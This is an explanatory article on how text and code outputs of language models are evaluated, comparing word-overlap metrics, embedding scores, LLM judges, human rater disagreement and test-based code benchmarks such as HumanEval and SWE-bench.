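Language models can cheaply write five references per question. But model-written texts tend to vary less than human ones, and five references that make the same choices would cover little more of the range of acceptable answers than one. Casola and colleagues therefore warn that replacing human references with model-written ones could introduce a bias.

### Comparing meaning instead of words

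Embedding similarity is meant to solve the wording problem. A language model converts each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with related meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The usual score for two vectors **u** and **v** is their cosine similarity:

cos(**u**, **v**) = **u** · **v** / (‖**u**‖ ‖**v**‖)

It is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

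BERTScore, which Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, introduced, compares individual tokens instead of whole texts. Each token gets a vector that depends on the words around it. The program finds the most similar token in the other text for each one, and then averages these similarities. Suppose the reference is "restart router", the response is "reboot the box", and the similarities (invented for this example) are as follows:

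| | reboot | the | box |
|---|---|---|---|
| **restart** | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| **router** | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Recall averages the best match score for each word in the reference, which gives (0.9 + 0.7)/2 = 0.80. Precision does the same for each word in the response, which gives (0.9 + 0.3 + 0.7)/3 = 0.63. The final score is their harmonic mean, about 0.71. Word-overlap F1 would be 0 because the texts share no words.

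Zhang and colleagues illustrate the advantage with the reference "people like foreign cars". BLEU gives a higher score to "people like visiting places abroad" than to "consumers prefer imported cars", although only the second sentence is a paraphrase. They tested BERTScore on the output of 363 translation and image captioning systems and found that it agreed with human judgements better than earlier metrics did. In both tasks, the source sentence or picture fixes most of the content, so much of the difference between good outputs is in their wording.

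BERTScore probably doesn't solve the opposite problem, where a small change of wording ruins the advice. In the earlier near-copy with "seconds" instead of "minutes", eight of the nine words still have an exact match, and "seconds" and "minutes" appear in very similar contexts.

The program's score also doesn't show whether a tip missing from the reference is good advice. If the reference is about restarting the router, it has no real counterpart to "Move the router off the floor." The program still matches the tip's words to the nearest ones in the reference, so the score partly reflects the shared subject.

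Whole-text embeddings have the same weakness. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, measured it on responses from 43 models. Responses to different prompts had a median cosine similarity of about 0.11. When two responses answered the same prompt with different ideas, such as one comparing time to a river and the other to a thief, the median was 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8. Much of the similarity between two answers therefore came from their shared prompt.

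This result also weakens a well-known claim that chatbots nearly all give the same answers. *Artificial Hivemind* collected 50 responses from each model to each of 100 prompts. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between a model's responses to one prompt was above 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues show that responses with different ideas score only slightly below this threshold. That doesn't explain all of the similarity, because pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often as the different-idea pairs in Schaeffer and colleagues' study.

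Chatbots repeat some ideas far more than others, so the wifi example's assumption of random choice is unrealistic for them. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the responses used a river. If the reference also used a river, most responses would match its main idea, and the metric would mainly penalise the unusual ones, including any that readers preferred.

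### Reddit questions with many human answers

Krishnappa, Das and colleagues (2026), in *RECOM*, examine how these metrics behave on open-ended questions with many human answers.

The study sampled questions from the most discussed posts made on the Reddit forum r/AskReddit in September 2025, after the developers had finished training all the models in the study. It excluded every question that any model declined to answer, which left 11,528. The references were the direct replies to each post, with a median of 14 per question. Five open models with 7 to 10 billion parameters answered each question in under 50 words.

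For a baseline, the researchers compared each question's replies with a model's answer to a different question. A useful metric should score these mismatched answers much lower than the real ones. It should also separate better models from worse ones. The researchers measured this separation with Cohen's *d*, the average difference between two models' scores divided by the standard deviation of the differences. By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

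| Metric (scores out of 100) | Five models | Mismatched answers | Largest gap between two models (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 (single words only) | 21.1–22.6 | 16.6 | under 0.14 |
| ROUGE-L | 16.7–21.8 | 12.3 | 0.40 |
| BERTScore precision | 84.8–86.7 | 83.5 | 0.63 |
| Cosine similarity | 28.6–29.2 | 4.7 | under 0.1 |

The levels aren't comparable between rows, partly because cosine similarity is an average over all the replies, while the other metrics use only the best match. With 14 or more replies, even an answer to the wrong question usually shares some common words with one of them, which helps explain the high BLEU-1 baseline.

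BERTScore's baseline is higher still. A precision of 86 sounds excellent, but an irrelevant answer gets 83.5. Zhang and colleagues had suggested rescaling the score with *b*, the average for random pairs of sentences:

rescaled score = (score − *b*) / (1 − *b*)

This makes the numbers easier to read but leaves the ranking unchanged. On Reddit, the models then scored between 16.7 and 27.1 on precision, and the mismatched answers scored 9.5.

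Cosine similarity was by far the best at separating real answers from mismatched ones, with a *d* of about 2, but it gave all five models almost the same score. Krishnappa and colleagues suspect the cause is the embedding models' training, which pulls texts on the same topic together, but they did not test this.

BERTScore precision separated the models most clearly, but its ranking closely followed answer length. Qwen2.5-7B came first with an average of 12 words, while Llama-3.1-8B and Granite 3.1, with about 32 words each, came last. When the researchers fitted a line that predicted the score from the word count and compared what was left over, the largest gap between models fell from 0.63 to 0.09. This correction could also remove a real difference in quality if the shorter answers were better. The gap for MoverScore, another embedding metric, started smaller and fell only from 0.37 to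 0.34.

Three LLM judges also had trouble separating the models. They rated answers to 1,000 of the questions on a scale of 1 to 5, and gave real answers 4.1 to 4.6 for relevance and mismatched ones about 1.2. When they rated how well the answers reflected the Reddit replies, the largest gap between two models was only 0.10 to 0.16. The largest gap on relevance was 0.40 to 0.57, but the judges favoured longer answers, whereas BERTScore precision had been higher for shorter ones.

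The five models may be close in quality. Without human ratings, the study can't show whether the metrics missed real differences or there was little difference to detect. It does show that a metric can identify an answer to the right question without being able to identify the better answer. Reddit replies are also an imperfect standard of quality, since they include jokes and personal stories, and a popular opinion can be wrong.

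### Readers who want different things

Even if a metric interpreted every tip correctly, readers could still disagree about which answer was best. Someone who wants the wifi back before a meeting may prefer two sentences, while someone whose connection drops every week may want a full list of causes. *Natural Language Generation* (2025) points out that evaluators of humour and metaphor also have to account for demographic and cultural differences.

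Most datasets have too few ratings per response to show how much people disagree. Infinity-Chat, the dataset released with *Artificial Hivemind*, has 25 per response. For each of 50 open-ended prompts, the researchers grouped model responses by similarity and took one from each of 15 groups, so that raters would see a variety of answers. People rated these responses from 1 to 5 and also compared ten pairs of responses per prompt. In total, 2,296 people gave 31,250 judgements.

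In the comparisons, raters could call either response much better or slightly better, or call the two similar. The researchers measured disagreement with Shannon entropy:

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*

Here *pᵢ* is the share of raters who chose option *i*. Entropy is 0 if all 25 choose the same option, and about 2.32 if they split evenly among the five. Most pairs had entropies towards the high end of this range. Some of this disagreement may be guesswork rather than taste, because raters were told to follow their intuition when unsure.

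Such disagreement limits how often a metric can agree with readers. If 60% of readers prefer the short wifi answer and 40% prefer the long one, a metric that ignores who is reading can agree with at most 60% of them. If half the pairs in a test split this way and the other half split 90 to 10, the metric can agree with readers at most 75% of the time.

*Artificial Hivemind* also reports that automatic scores match human ratings less closely when people disagree about a response. Across all 750 rated responses, the rank correlation with the average human rating was 0.31 for LLM judges and 0.33 for reward models. On the 30 responses where people disagreed most, as measured by the entropy of their ratings, the correlations were 0.07 and −0.07.

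That drop is weaker evidence than it looks, because a correlation based on 30 responses has a standard error of nearly 0.2. Responses that divide people also tend to have average ratings near the middle of the scale, which leaves less variation to predict. The drop also depends on how disagreement is measured. When the researchers instead ranked responses by the share of raters outside the largest group, reward models had a correlation of 0.38 on the top 30, slightly higher than on the full set.

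Adding more references doesn't show which answer a particular reader would want. If an evaluator collected both short and long answers about a wifi problem as references, a good metric would give full marks to either style, even when a long list of causes was sent to someone with two minutes before a meeting.

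## How string matching fared on summaries, explanations and dialogue

A string-matching score can disagree with people's ratings because the metric measures the wrong thing, the reference is a poor answer, or the raters disagree with each other so much that no metric could match them. Each problem needs a different remedy, but most studies that compared these scores with human ratings had more than one of them.

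### Replies in conversation

By 2016, several research groups were scoring dialogue systems with BLEU, usually against the one reply a person had given. Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016), in *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, tested whether the scores matched human judgement. They took 20 casual conversations from Twitter and 20 about technical problems with the Ubuntu operating system. Each conversation had five possible replies: one from a human writer, three from different dialogue systems, and one picked at random from elsewhere in the data. Volunteers from a computer science department rated how appropriate each reply was from 1 to 5. The researchers dropped two volunteers who agreed poorly with the rest, leaving 23.

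| Rank correlation with the human ratings | Twitter | Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Similarity of averaged word embeddings | 0.23 | −0.14 |
| One half of the raters against the other half | 0.95 | 0.96 |

With 100 replies in each collection, the standard error is about 0.1, so none of the metrics' figures for Ubuntu is reliably different from zero. The random replies should have made the task easier, because a metric could do fairly well just by giving these off-topic replies low scores.

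Rater disagreement explains almost none of this. If two halves of a panel correlate at 0.95, a metric that captured their shared judgement perfectly would correlate with the whole panel's average at about 0.99. The remaining explanations are the metric and the use of a single reference, whose effects can't be separated in this study. More references would probably have helped a little, as they did in the later dialogue study by Gupta and colleagues.

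Even BLEU-2's correlation of 0.36 depended partly on punctuation and very common words, which hardly affect meaning. When Liu and colleagues removed them, it fell to 0.20. Length also affected scores on BLEU-1, which counts single words. Replies close to the reference in length averaged 0.17 and the others averaged 0.10, although people rated the two groups about equally. Only four replies scored noticeably above zero on BLEU-4, and its correlation came mostly from smoothing, which let shared words and word pairs count for a tiny amount.

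Embedding-based scores also produced some odd errors. One Twitter user said they had never felt sadder, and asked whether the other person really wanted to hear the long story. The reply "i'm just so happy for you" got a high embedding score but a low human rating. The researchers suspect that the vector for "happy" was close to the one for "welcome", a word in the reference reply.

### Why a metric can rank systems well and single answers badly

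Liu and colleagues also compared whole systems, where the embedding scores looked much better. On the full Ubuntu test set, a more advanced neural model scored 0.58 and a basic one 0.13. The metric had no reliable correlation with the ratings of single Ubuntu replies, but someone who saw only these averages might have concluded that it worked.

The two results are compatible because averaging removes random errors. Suppose that a metric's score for an answer is the answer's true quality plus a random error. If *Q* is the variance of the quality and *E* the variance of the error, the correlation between score and quality is

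*r* = √(*Q*/(*Q* + *E*))

With *Q* = 1 and *E* = 24, the answer-level correlation is 0.2, about what several metrics achieved on Twitter.

Now suppose an evaluator averages the scores of 500 answers from each chatbot. The error variance falls to 24/500, or 0.048. The variance of quality also falls, because each chatbot's good and bad answers average out, but the differences between chatbots remain. If those differences make up a tenth of the original variance, *Q* is about 0.1, and the system-level correlation is √(0.1/0.148), or 0.82. With 5,000 answers per chatbot, it would be 0.98.

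Averaging doesn't remove errors that affect one chatbot consistently, such as the points a chatbot loses because it tends to use numbered lists. Suppose these constant differences between chatbots account for 0.4 of the 24 units of error variance. The answer-level correlation is still 0.2, but the system-level correlation can't rise above √(0.1/0.5), or 0.45, however many questions the test has.

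A metric can therefore rank systems usefully even if its scores correlate poorly with human ratings of individual answers. But a metric that ranks one group of systems well may not do so after a system with a different style is added.

### News summaries and their references

In *SummEval*, Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) tested 14 metrics on 16 models' summaries of 100 news articles. Three experts who had written about summarisation and five crowd workers rated every summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, factual consistency with the article, fluency, and relevance (whether it picked out the important content). The researchers computed each metric with 11 reference summaries per article and compared its ranking of the models with the experts'.

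They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs of systems that two rankings put in the same order minus the share put in opposite orders.

| Kendall's τ with expert ratings | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 (single words) | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| ROUGE-3 (three-word sequences) | 0.22 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
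| BLEU | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.22 |

For relevance, ROUGE-L ordered about 62% of the pairs of systems the same way as the experts, and ROUGE-1 about 71%, compared with 50% for guessing. With so few systems, Kendall's τ, which measures this agreement, has a standard error of nearly 0.2. ROUGE-L's figures could therefore have arisen even if its scores were unrelated to the experts' judgments, and part of the gap between ROUGE-L and ROUGE-1 could be due to chance.

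ROUGE-3's high score of 0.71 for consistency may be due largely to copying. Most of these models copied long passages from the article, which tends to keep the facts right, and Fabbri and colleagues suggest that this made matching longer word sequences more effective. The average length of the copied passages had a τ of 0.65 with consistency, and it can be computed without a reference. A score that works this way would be much less useful for a model that puts the facts in its own words.

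The references themselves were often poor. The articles came from CNN/DailyMail, a dataset that uses the bullet points published with each article as its reference summary. Strung together, the bullet points often read badly, and some included links to other stories, such as an invitation to click for the latest Manchester United news. The experts rated them below a rule that simply copied the first three sentences of the article:

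| Average expert rating | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dataset's reference | 3.26 | 4.47 | 4.79 | 3.77 |
| First three sentences of the article | 4.16 | 4.98 | 4.94 | 4.14 |
| Pegasus, one of the best models | 4.16 | 4.91 | 4.88 | 4.26 |

If the only reference is one of these bullet-point summaries, a model can lose points for writing a better summary. But the bullet points can't fully explain the weak correlations, because 10 of the 11 references for each article were additional summaries from another project.

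The crowd workers and experts also disagreed, with a correlation of nearly zero between the crowd's average scores and the experts' scores for the same summaries. Testing ROUGE against the crowd alone would therefore have meant using quite a different standard. The experts gave one well-written summary full marks for fluency, while the crowd gave it 3.4. Another summary contained the words "camera camera camera", and the experts gave it 1.7 for fluency while the crowd gave it 2.8.

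Even the experts did not agree well at first, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.41 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Alpha rose to 0.71 after a second round, in which they rechecked the scores that differed most. They could see each other's scores during the recheck, which may have brought their scores closer.

Fabbri and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Owczarzak and others, which found that inconsistent ratings harm a ranking of systems less than a ranking of individual summaries. The reason is the same as for a metric's random errors.

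### Long explanations

An explanation has no source article to limit its content. In *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021) used questions from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five, such as how jellyfish function without brains. They built a system that looked up Wikipedia passages and then wrote an answer of a paragraph or more. The system reached the top of a public leaderboard whose score combined the quality of the lookup with ROUGE-L.

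The researchers then replaced the passages with random ones from Wikipedia. ROUGE-L hardly changed, falling from 24.4 to 24.2 out of 100. People also saw little difference between the answers, so the steady score doesn't by itself show that the metric failed. They preferred the answer written with the relevant passages 40% of the time and the one written with random passages 33% of the time, and called the rest ties. The system made almost no use of the passages. One likely reason is that at least 81% of the test questions had a paraphrase in the training data, so the system could often answer without looking anything up.

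There is much better evidence against ROUGE-L in the scores of some answers that nobody would want:

| Answer | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| RAG, an earlier system | 16.1 |
| A random answer to some other question | 16.2 |
| BART + DPR, another earlier system | 18.5 |
| The question itself, repeated five times | 20.0 |
| The longest human answer | 21.2 |
| Krishna and colleagues' system | 24.4 |

Repeating the question as the answer scored higher on string matching than two real systems did, because the question often contains words that any answer to it will use. The new system also scored higher than the human answers, although volunteers preferred the human answer 68% of the time and the system's only 14%.

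This is the clearest case of the metric itself failing. The volunteers liked the human answers that served as references, so the references were not the problem, and the preference is too lopsided to be explained by rater disagreement.

Length probably contributed, since the system's answers averaged 187 words and their ROUGE-L fell when Krishna and colleagues cut them short. The human score may also be a little low because Reddit users can read the existing answers before writing their own and may choose to say something different.

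The volunteers found the task hard. Most were computer science students who knew little about many of the topics, and they spent about two minutes on each pair. They noticed when an answer went off topic but struggled to check technical claims, so their choices are better evidence of relevance than of accuracy.

### Summaries by a model that had not learned from the references

Nearly all the models in SummEval had trained on the dataset's reference summaries. In *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*, Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022) tested an instruction-tuned GPT-3 that, as far as they knew, had not trained on them. They gave it only the article and a request for a summary of a certain length. They compared it with BRIO, which had trained on the references and had the best published scores, and with T0, which had trained on many tasks, including some of these summaries.

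The researchers collected 100 CNN articles and 100 BBC articles from 2022. Three people read the summaries of each article and chose the best and the worst. By majority vote, GPT-3's summary was the best for 58% of the CNN articles and 57% of the BBC articles, while BRIO's was the best for 36% and 20%.

ROUGE-L ranked the two models in the opposite order. GPT-3 scored 24.7 to BRIO's 31.4 on CNN articles, and 20.6 to BRIO's 41.0 on BBC articles. Until then, researchers had generally trusted ROUGE when the gap was five points or more. BERTScore also ranked GPT-3 lower, so exact-word matching was not the only problem.

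The ROUGE scores and the votes come from different articles, because the researchers computed ROUGE on older test sets that already had references. The evidence for the reversal is therefore indirect, but the difference in articles seems unlikely to explain a 20-point gap.

ROUGE-L seems to have given higher scores to models that imitated the style of the references, whether or not readers liked that style. T0 scored higher than GPT-3 on the three collections whose references it had trained on, but slightly lower on the fourth, which it had not trained on (21.4 against 22.2).

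The references were partly responsible for the reversal. The BBC set uses the first sentence of each article as a summary of the rest. That sentence can contain facts that appear nowhere else in the article, and models trained on such examples often make up details. Goyal and colleagues had no better references to try, so they couldn't tell how much of the reversal came from the references and how much from the metric.

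Readers disagreed too. The three raters unanimously chose GPT-3 for fewer than 30% of the articles, and for more than 60% of the CNN articles, at least one rater chose BRIO. This disagreement is a good reason not to expect any metric to pick the winner for every article, but it doesn't explain the reversal, because raters clearly preferred GPT-3 overall.

Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, collected new reference summaries from freelance writers. They conclude that earlier studies underestimated how well people summarise because their references were poor. Raters judged the language models' summaries to be about as good as the freelancers', though the two groups differed widely in style, including how much they paraphrased. So even with these better references, string matching could give very different scores to summaries that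 readers consider equally good.

### Summaries that have to follow an instruction

An evaluator can isolate the effect of the reference by changing only the reference and keeping the responses and the metric fixed. Skopek, Aralikatte and colleagues (2023) did this in *Towards Better Evaluation of Instruction-Following* with riSum, a dataset with 100 short documents, including emails, news articles and restaurant reviews. GPT-4 wrote three instructions for each document, such as a request to describe the purpose of an agreement mentioned in an email. Three models responded to every instruction, producing 900 responses.

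At least three people then judged whether each response followed the instruction, and rated how well on a scale of 1 to 5. The researchers used a combined ROUGE score with two sets of references, one written by GPT-4 and one by a large version of Google's PaLM 2.

The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, measures how well the score predicted the yes-or-no judgements. It is the probability that a randomly chosen response that follows its instruction scores higher than one that doesn't, so guessing would give 50%. ROUGE reached 79.5% with the GPT-4 references and 71.1% with the PaLM 2 references. When ROUGE ranked the three responses to the same instruction, it put roughly 35% of the pairs in the wrong order with the GPT-4 references. With the PaLM 2 references it got roughly 47% wrong, which is close to guessing.

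The difference must come from the references, though not necessarily because GPT-4's were better answers. Two of the three responding models were smaller PaLM 2 models, and related models tend to use similar wording. When ROUGE with the PaLM 2 references gave its highest score to a different response than the one people preferred, that response came from the PaLM family 93% of the time. A high figure is expected when two of the three models are PaLM models, but the figure was only about 72% for LLM judges built on the same PaLM 2 model.

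GPT-4's references may have had the opposite advantage. The third responding model was GPT-3.5, from the same family as GPT-4, and people judged that it followed instructions 94% of the time, against 81% and 85% for the other two. Some of the 79.5% could therefore be because the references happened to come from the same family as the best model in the test.

The raters agreed moderately on whether a response followed the instruction (alpha of 0.54), but hardly at all on how well it did so on a 1-to-5 scale (alpha of 0.11). Even a good metric would look weak against ratings that inconsistent, so it is hard to interpret the 0.47 correlation between the average rating and ROUGE using GPT-4's references. The yes-or-no results are more informative.

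### Factual answers from newer models

In *KnowMT-Bench*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared string matching with a score for factual content. Their test has 801 questions about medicine, finance and law, with reference answers that average about 75 words. They tested 13 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google released in 2026.

The factual score is an F1 score based on facts instead of words. Recall is the share of the reference's facts that the response supports, and precision is the share of the response's statements that the reference supports. Language models split the answers into statements and check them. On 1,687 items that people also labelled, the checker's F1 against the majority label was 84%.

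Chen and colleagues report that ROUGE-L and BLEU-4 both tend to rise with the factual score. The relation is loose, however. In their results for questions asked on their own, ROUGE-L has a correlation of about 0.32 with the factual score across the 13 models, and with so few models the standard error is nearly 0.3. Some models rank very differently on the two measures:

| Model | Factual score | ROUGE-L | Tokens per correct fact |
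|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29.0 | 23.5 | 226 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 28.2 | 18.7 | 280 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.4 | 12.4 | 674 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 21.6 | 13.2 | 604 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.4 | 21.2 | 404 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro came second on facts and ninth on ROUGE-L. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, came last on facts and third on ROUGE-L.

String matching tended to undervalue reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. The researchers normally scored only the final answer, so they suspect that reasoning subtly changes the answer's style. Length seems at least as likely an explanation. The three models with the lowest ROUGE-L scores were all reasoning models and used the most tokens per correct fact. Extra text lowers ROUGE-L even when it is accurate. When a model ran out of space before giving a final answer, the researchers scored its reasoning instead,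 which may have lowered some scores further.

The factual score depends on the same references and is not a human rating of quality. If a response includes a correct and useful fact that the reference leaves out, the response's precision falls. The comparison therefore shows that string matching can miss facts that are in the reference, but it doesn't test whether the references were complete or what readers would have preferred.

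String matching also exaggerated a change within a single model. Chen and colleagues repeated the questions at the end of short conversations in which the model had already answered some related ones. GPT-4o's factual score fell by 3%, but its ROUGE-L fell by 11% and its BLEU-4 by 24%.

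## Code: comparing text against running the program

String matching misjudges programs for the same reason it misjudges advice, because correct answers can look very different. But an evaluator can also run a program and see what it does. Suppose this is the reference answer to the earlier request for a function that removes duplicates from a list and keeps the order, written in the programming language Python:

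```
def dedupe(items):
    seen = set()
    result = []
    for x in items:
        if x not in seen:
            seen.add(x)
            result.append(x)
    return result
```

The function goes through the list and copies each item to `result` unless it has already come up. Another programmer could do this in one line, because a Python dictionary stores each key only once and remembers the order in which the keys arrived:

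```
def dedupe(items):
    return list(dict.fromkeys(items))
```

A near-copy of the reference differs by one token, ending with `return seen` instead of `return result`. The function is wrong because `seen` is a set, which doesn't keep its items in order. The scores below leave out punctuation and the opening line, which all three functions share.

| Compared with the reference | Correct? | Word-overlap F1 | BLEU |
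|---|---|---|---|
| The one-line version | Yes | 0.16 | 0 |
| The near-copy with `return seen` | No | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Running the functions shows which ones are correct. Given the list [3, 1, 3, 2], both correct versions return [3, 1, 2], and the near-copy returns an unordered set. A unit test automates this check by calling the function with a chosen input and comparing the output with the expected one. The test still needs a stored answer, but it stores the expected output rather than the code, so the code's wording doesn't matter.

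### HumanEval and pass@k

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. They wrote the problems by hand because their model, Codex, had trained on much of the world's public code, which contained solutions to many existing exercises.

They also tested whether BLEU could tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. They scored Codex's solutions against the reference solutions and plotted the scores for four randomly chosen problems. The scores of solutions that passed the tests overlapped heavily with those of solutions that failed. *VerilogEval* (2023) found the same overlap on two problems in Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. These plots show that BLEU is unreliable for judging a single solution, but they don't show how well it would rank whole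 models.

*CodeBLEU* (2020) had already tried to adapt string matching to programs:

CodeBLEU = α · BLEU + β · weighted BLEU + γ · syntax match + δ · data-flow match

Weighted BLEU gives the language's keywords, such as `for` and `return`, a different weight from other tokens. The syntax match is the share of the reference's grammatical structure that also occurs in the response. The data-flow match compares how values pass from one variable to another. It first renames the variables in order of appearance, as *Out of the BLEU* (2022) explains, so calling the list `output` instead of `result` doesn't lower that part of the score. But the one-line function would probably still score badly, because it has no loop and little of the reference's data flow, while the near-copy would still score well.

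A model can write many solutions to one problem, so Chen and colleagues reported pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* solutions passes all the tests. They generated *n* solutions per problem, counted the *c* that passed, and averaged this estimate over the problems:

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* solutions out of *n*, and C(*n* − *c*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* that all fail. With 10 solutions, of which 3 are correct, pass@1 is 1 − 7/10 = 0.30 and pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. The simpler formula 1 − (1 − *c*/*n*)ᵏ gives 0.83 for pass@5 and is too low on average.

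A high pass@k is useful only to someone who can recognise the correct solution. A further-trained version of Codex solved 37.7% of the problems with one attempt and 77.5% with 100 attempts. Picking one of the 100 by the probability the model assigned to it, without using the tests, solved 44.5%. Most chatbot users get one answer and have no tests, so pass@1 is closer to what they experience.

### Wrong solutions that pass

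Tests catch errors only in the cases somebody thought to include. Suppose a chatbot's function returns `list(set(items))`. In the standard version of Python, this turns [1, 1, 2, 3] into [1, 2, 3], so the function would pass a test with that input. But it also turns [3, 1, 3, 2] into [1, 2, 3], which is the wrong order.

Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, found almost exactly this error in a HumanEval solution that had passed. They increased the number of tests in the benchmark 80-fold by having ChatGPT write new inputs and then using a program to vary them. GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, so about one in seven of its passing solutions was wrong. Two open models that had scored no higher than ChatGPT on the original tests beat it on the expanded set. The researchers also found defects in 18 of HumanEval's own reference solutions,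 including one that rejected 31 December as invalid.

SWE-bench, a later benchmark, gives an AI agent a report of a bug or missing feature in a real open-source project, along with the project's code from before the fix. The agent writes a patch, or set of code changes. The benchmark then runs the tests that the developers wrote for their own fix, plus older tests that check whether anything else has broken. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 of these tasks, which software engineers screened for unfair tests and unclear descriptions.

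Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, used GPT-5 to write additional tests for SWE-bench Verified. Thirty leading agents had produced 11,041 patches that passed the original tests, and the new tests rejected 2,184 (20%) of them. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place. In one task, the code had to pass a database password to another program as text. The original test only used a password that was already text, so it accepted 25 patches that would fail if the password were stored as a number.

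Stricter tests can also reject good patches. Yu and colleagues had to revise the new tests for 53 tasks because those tests required details specific to the official fix. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) re-examined 90 patches, all for the web framework Django. It found that 8 of the 60 patches the additional tests had rejected were correct, and 3 of the 30 they had accepted were wrong. The 20% figure could therefore be too high or too low.

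Tests in newer benchmarks still miss some errors. *Veritas* (2026) reports that in 36 of 106 tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark, the official fix still got full marks after one piece of it was removed. However, agents may rarely leave out those pieces. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, an audit by Datacurve, the company behind DeepSWE, used a language model to decide which solutions were wrong and found that the benchmark's tests accepted wrong solutions only 0.3% of the time.

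### Correct solutions that fail

Tests written for one particular fix can reject other correct fixes. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently. Engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5%, the tests required implementation details that the task description left out. For example, one set of tests required a function called `get_annotation`, so a working fix failed if it used any other name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not mention.

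OpenAI chose tasks that o3 often failed, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But the 82 flawed tasks alone make up 16% of the 500.

OpenAI switched to SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor, and recommended it to other developers. It withdrew that recommendation after a second audit, described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The company estimates that about 30% of Pro's 731 tasks are broken. Some tests are too strict, and others let incomplete fixes through.

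Datacurve's audit also covered SWE-bench Pro and found that the benchmark's tests rejected 24% of correct solutions and accepted 8.5% of wrong ones. At these error rates, the share of rejected solutions that are actually correct rises from about 6% for a model that gets 20% of its solutions right to about half for a model that gets 80% right. A flawed benchmark can therefore be good enough for weak models but become misleading as models improve.

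The 24% figure can't hold for every model, though, because it would limit even a perfect model to 76%, and the best reported score is 80.3%. The 30 tasks in Datacurve's sample may have been unusually strict, or some models may have guessed or memorised the unstated details.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) found few cases where SWE-bench Verified's tests rejected a valid patch. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had project maintainers review 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues. The maintainers found a valid patch for only one of those issues. The patches came from 2024 and 2025 models, so weaker models may partly explain the low figure.

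Strict tests also affect training. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) audited SWE-Gym, a collection of tasks for training agents. In 1,091 of 2,265 tasks, the tests rejected at least one alternative fix that a language model considered reasonable. Models from both Anthropic and OpenAI agreed on 963 of these tasks.

### When the request is unclear

Sometimes a request is too vague for anyone to say whether a solution is correct. The request to remove duplicates doesn't specify whether "Apple" and "apple" are the same item, or whether the list can contain other lists, which would make both correct functions above crash. Whoever writes a test has to decide such questions, even if the user never did.

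*Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) discusses PatchDiff, an audit of 877 patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified. When the auditors ran all of the developers' tests instead of the benchmark's selection, 68 patches failed. Automatically generated tests flagged 260 patches for behaving differently from the official fix. The auditors examined 77 of these and judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, but couldn't decide about the other 51. Extra tests can reveal differences in behaviour but not which behaviour the user wanted.

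### Working code can still be bad code

A function can return the right result and still be too slow. If the reference checked `if x not in result` instead of using a set, it would need about five billion comparisons to process 100,000 different items. A test with a short list would not reveal the problem.

Working code can also be insecure. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025), the agent that solved the most tasks produced working code for 57% of them, but 79.3% of those solutions had security flaws. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) reports much better results on a different set of 48 tasks. Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 produced working code 94.2% of the time and secure code 87.1% of the time. Asking it for secure code raised the secure share to 91.2% but lowered the working share to 88.8%.

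Security tests aren't enough by themselves either. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) points out that a program that does nothing passes all of them, so its main score counts only code that both works and is secure.

Other programmers also have to read and maintain the code. In METR's study, four maintainers from three projects reviewed 265 AI-written patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. They would have refused to merge about half, even after METR adjusted for their strictness, since they accepted only 68% of the human patches that the projects had merged. Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the bug or broke other code, while others were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. The models had only one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after feedback.

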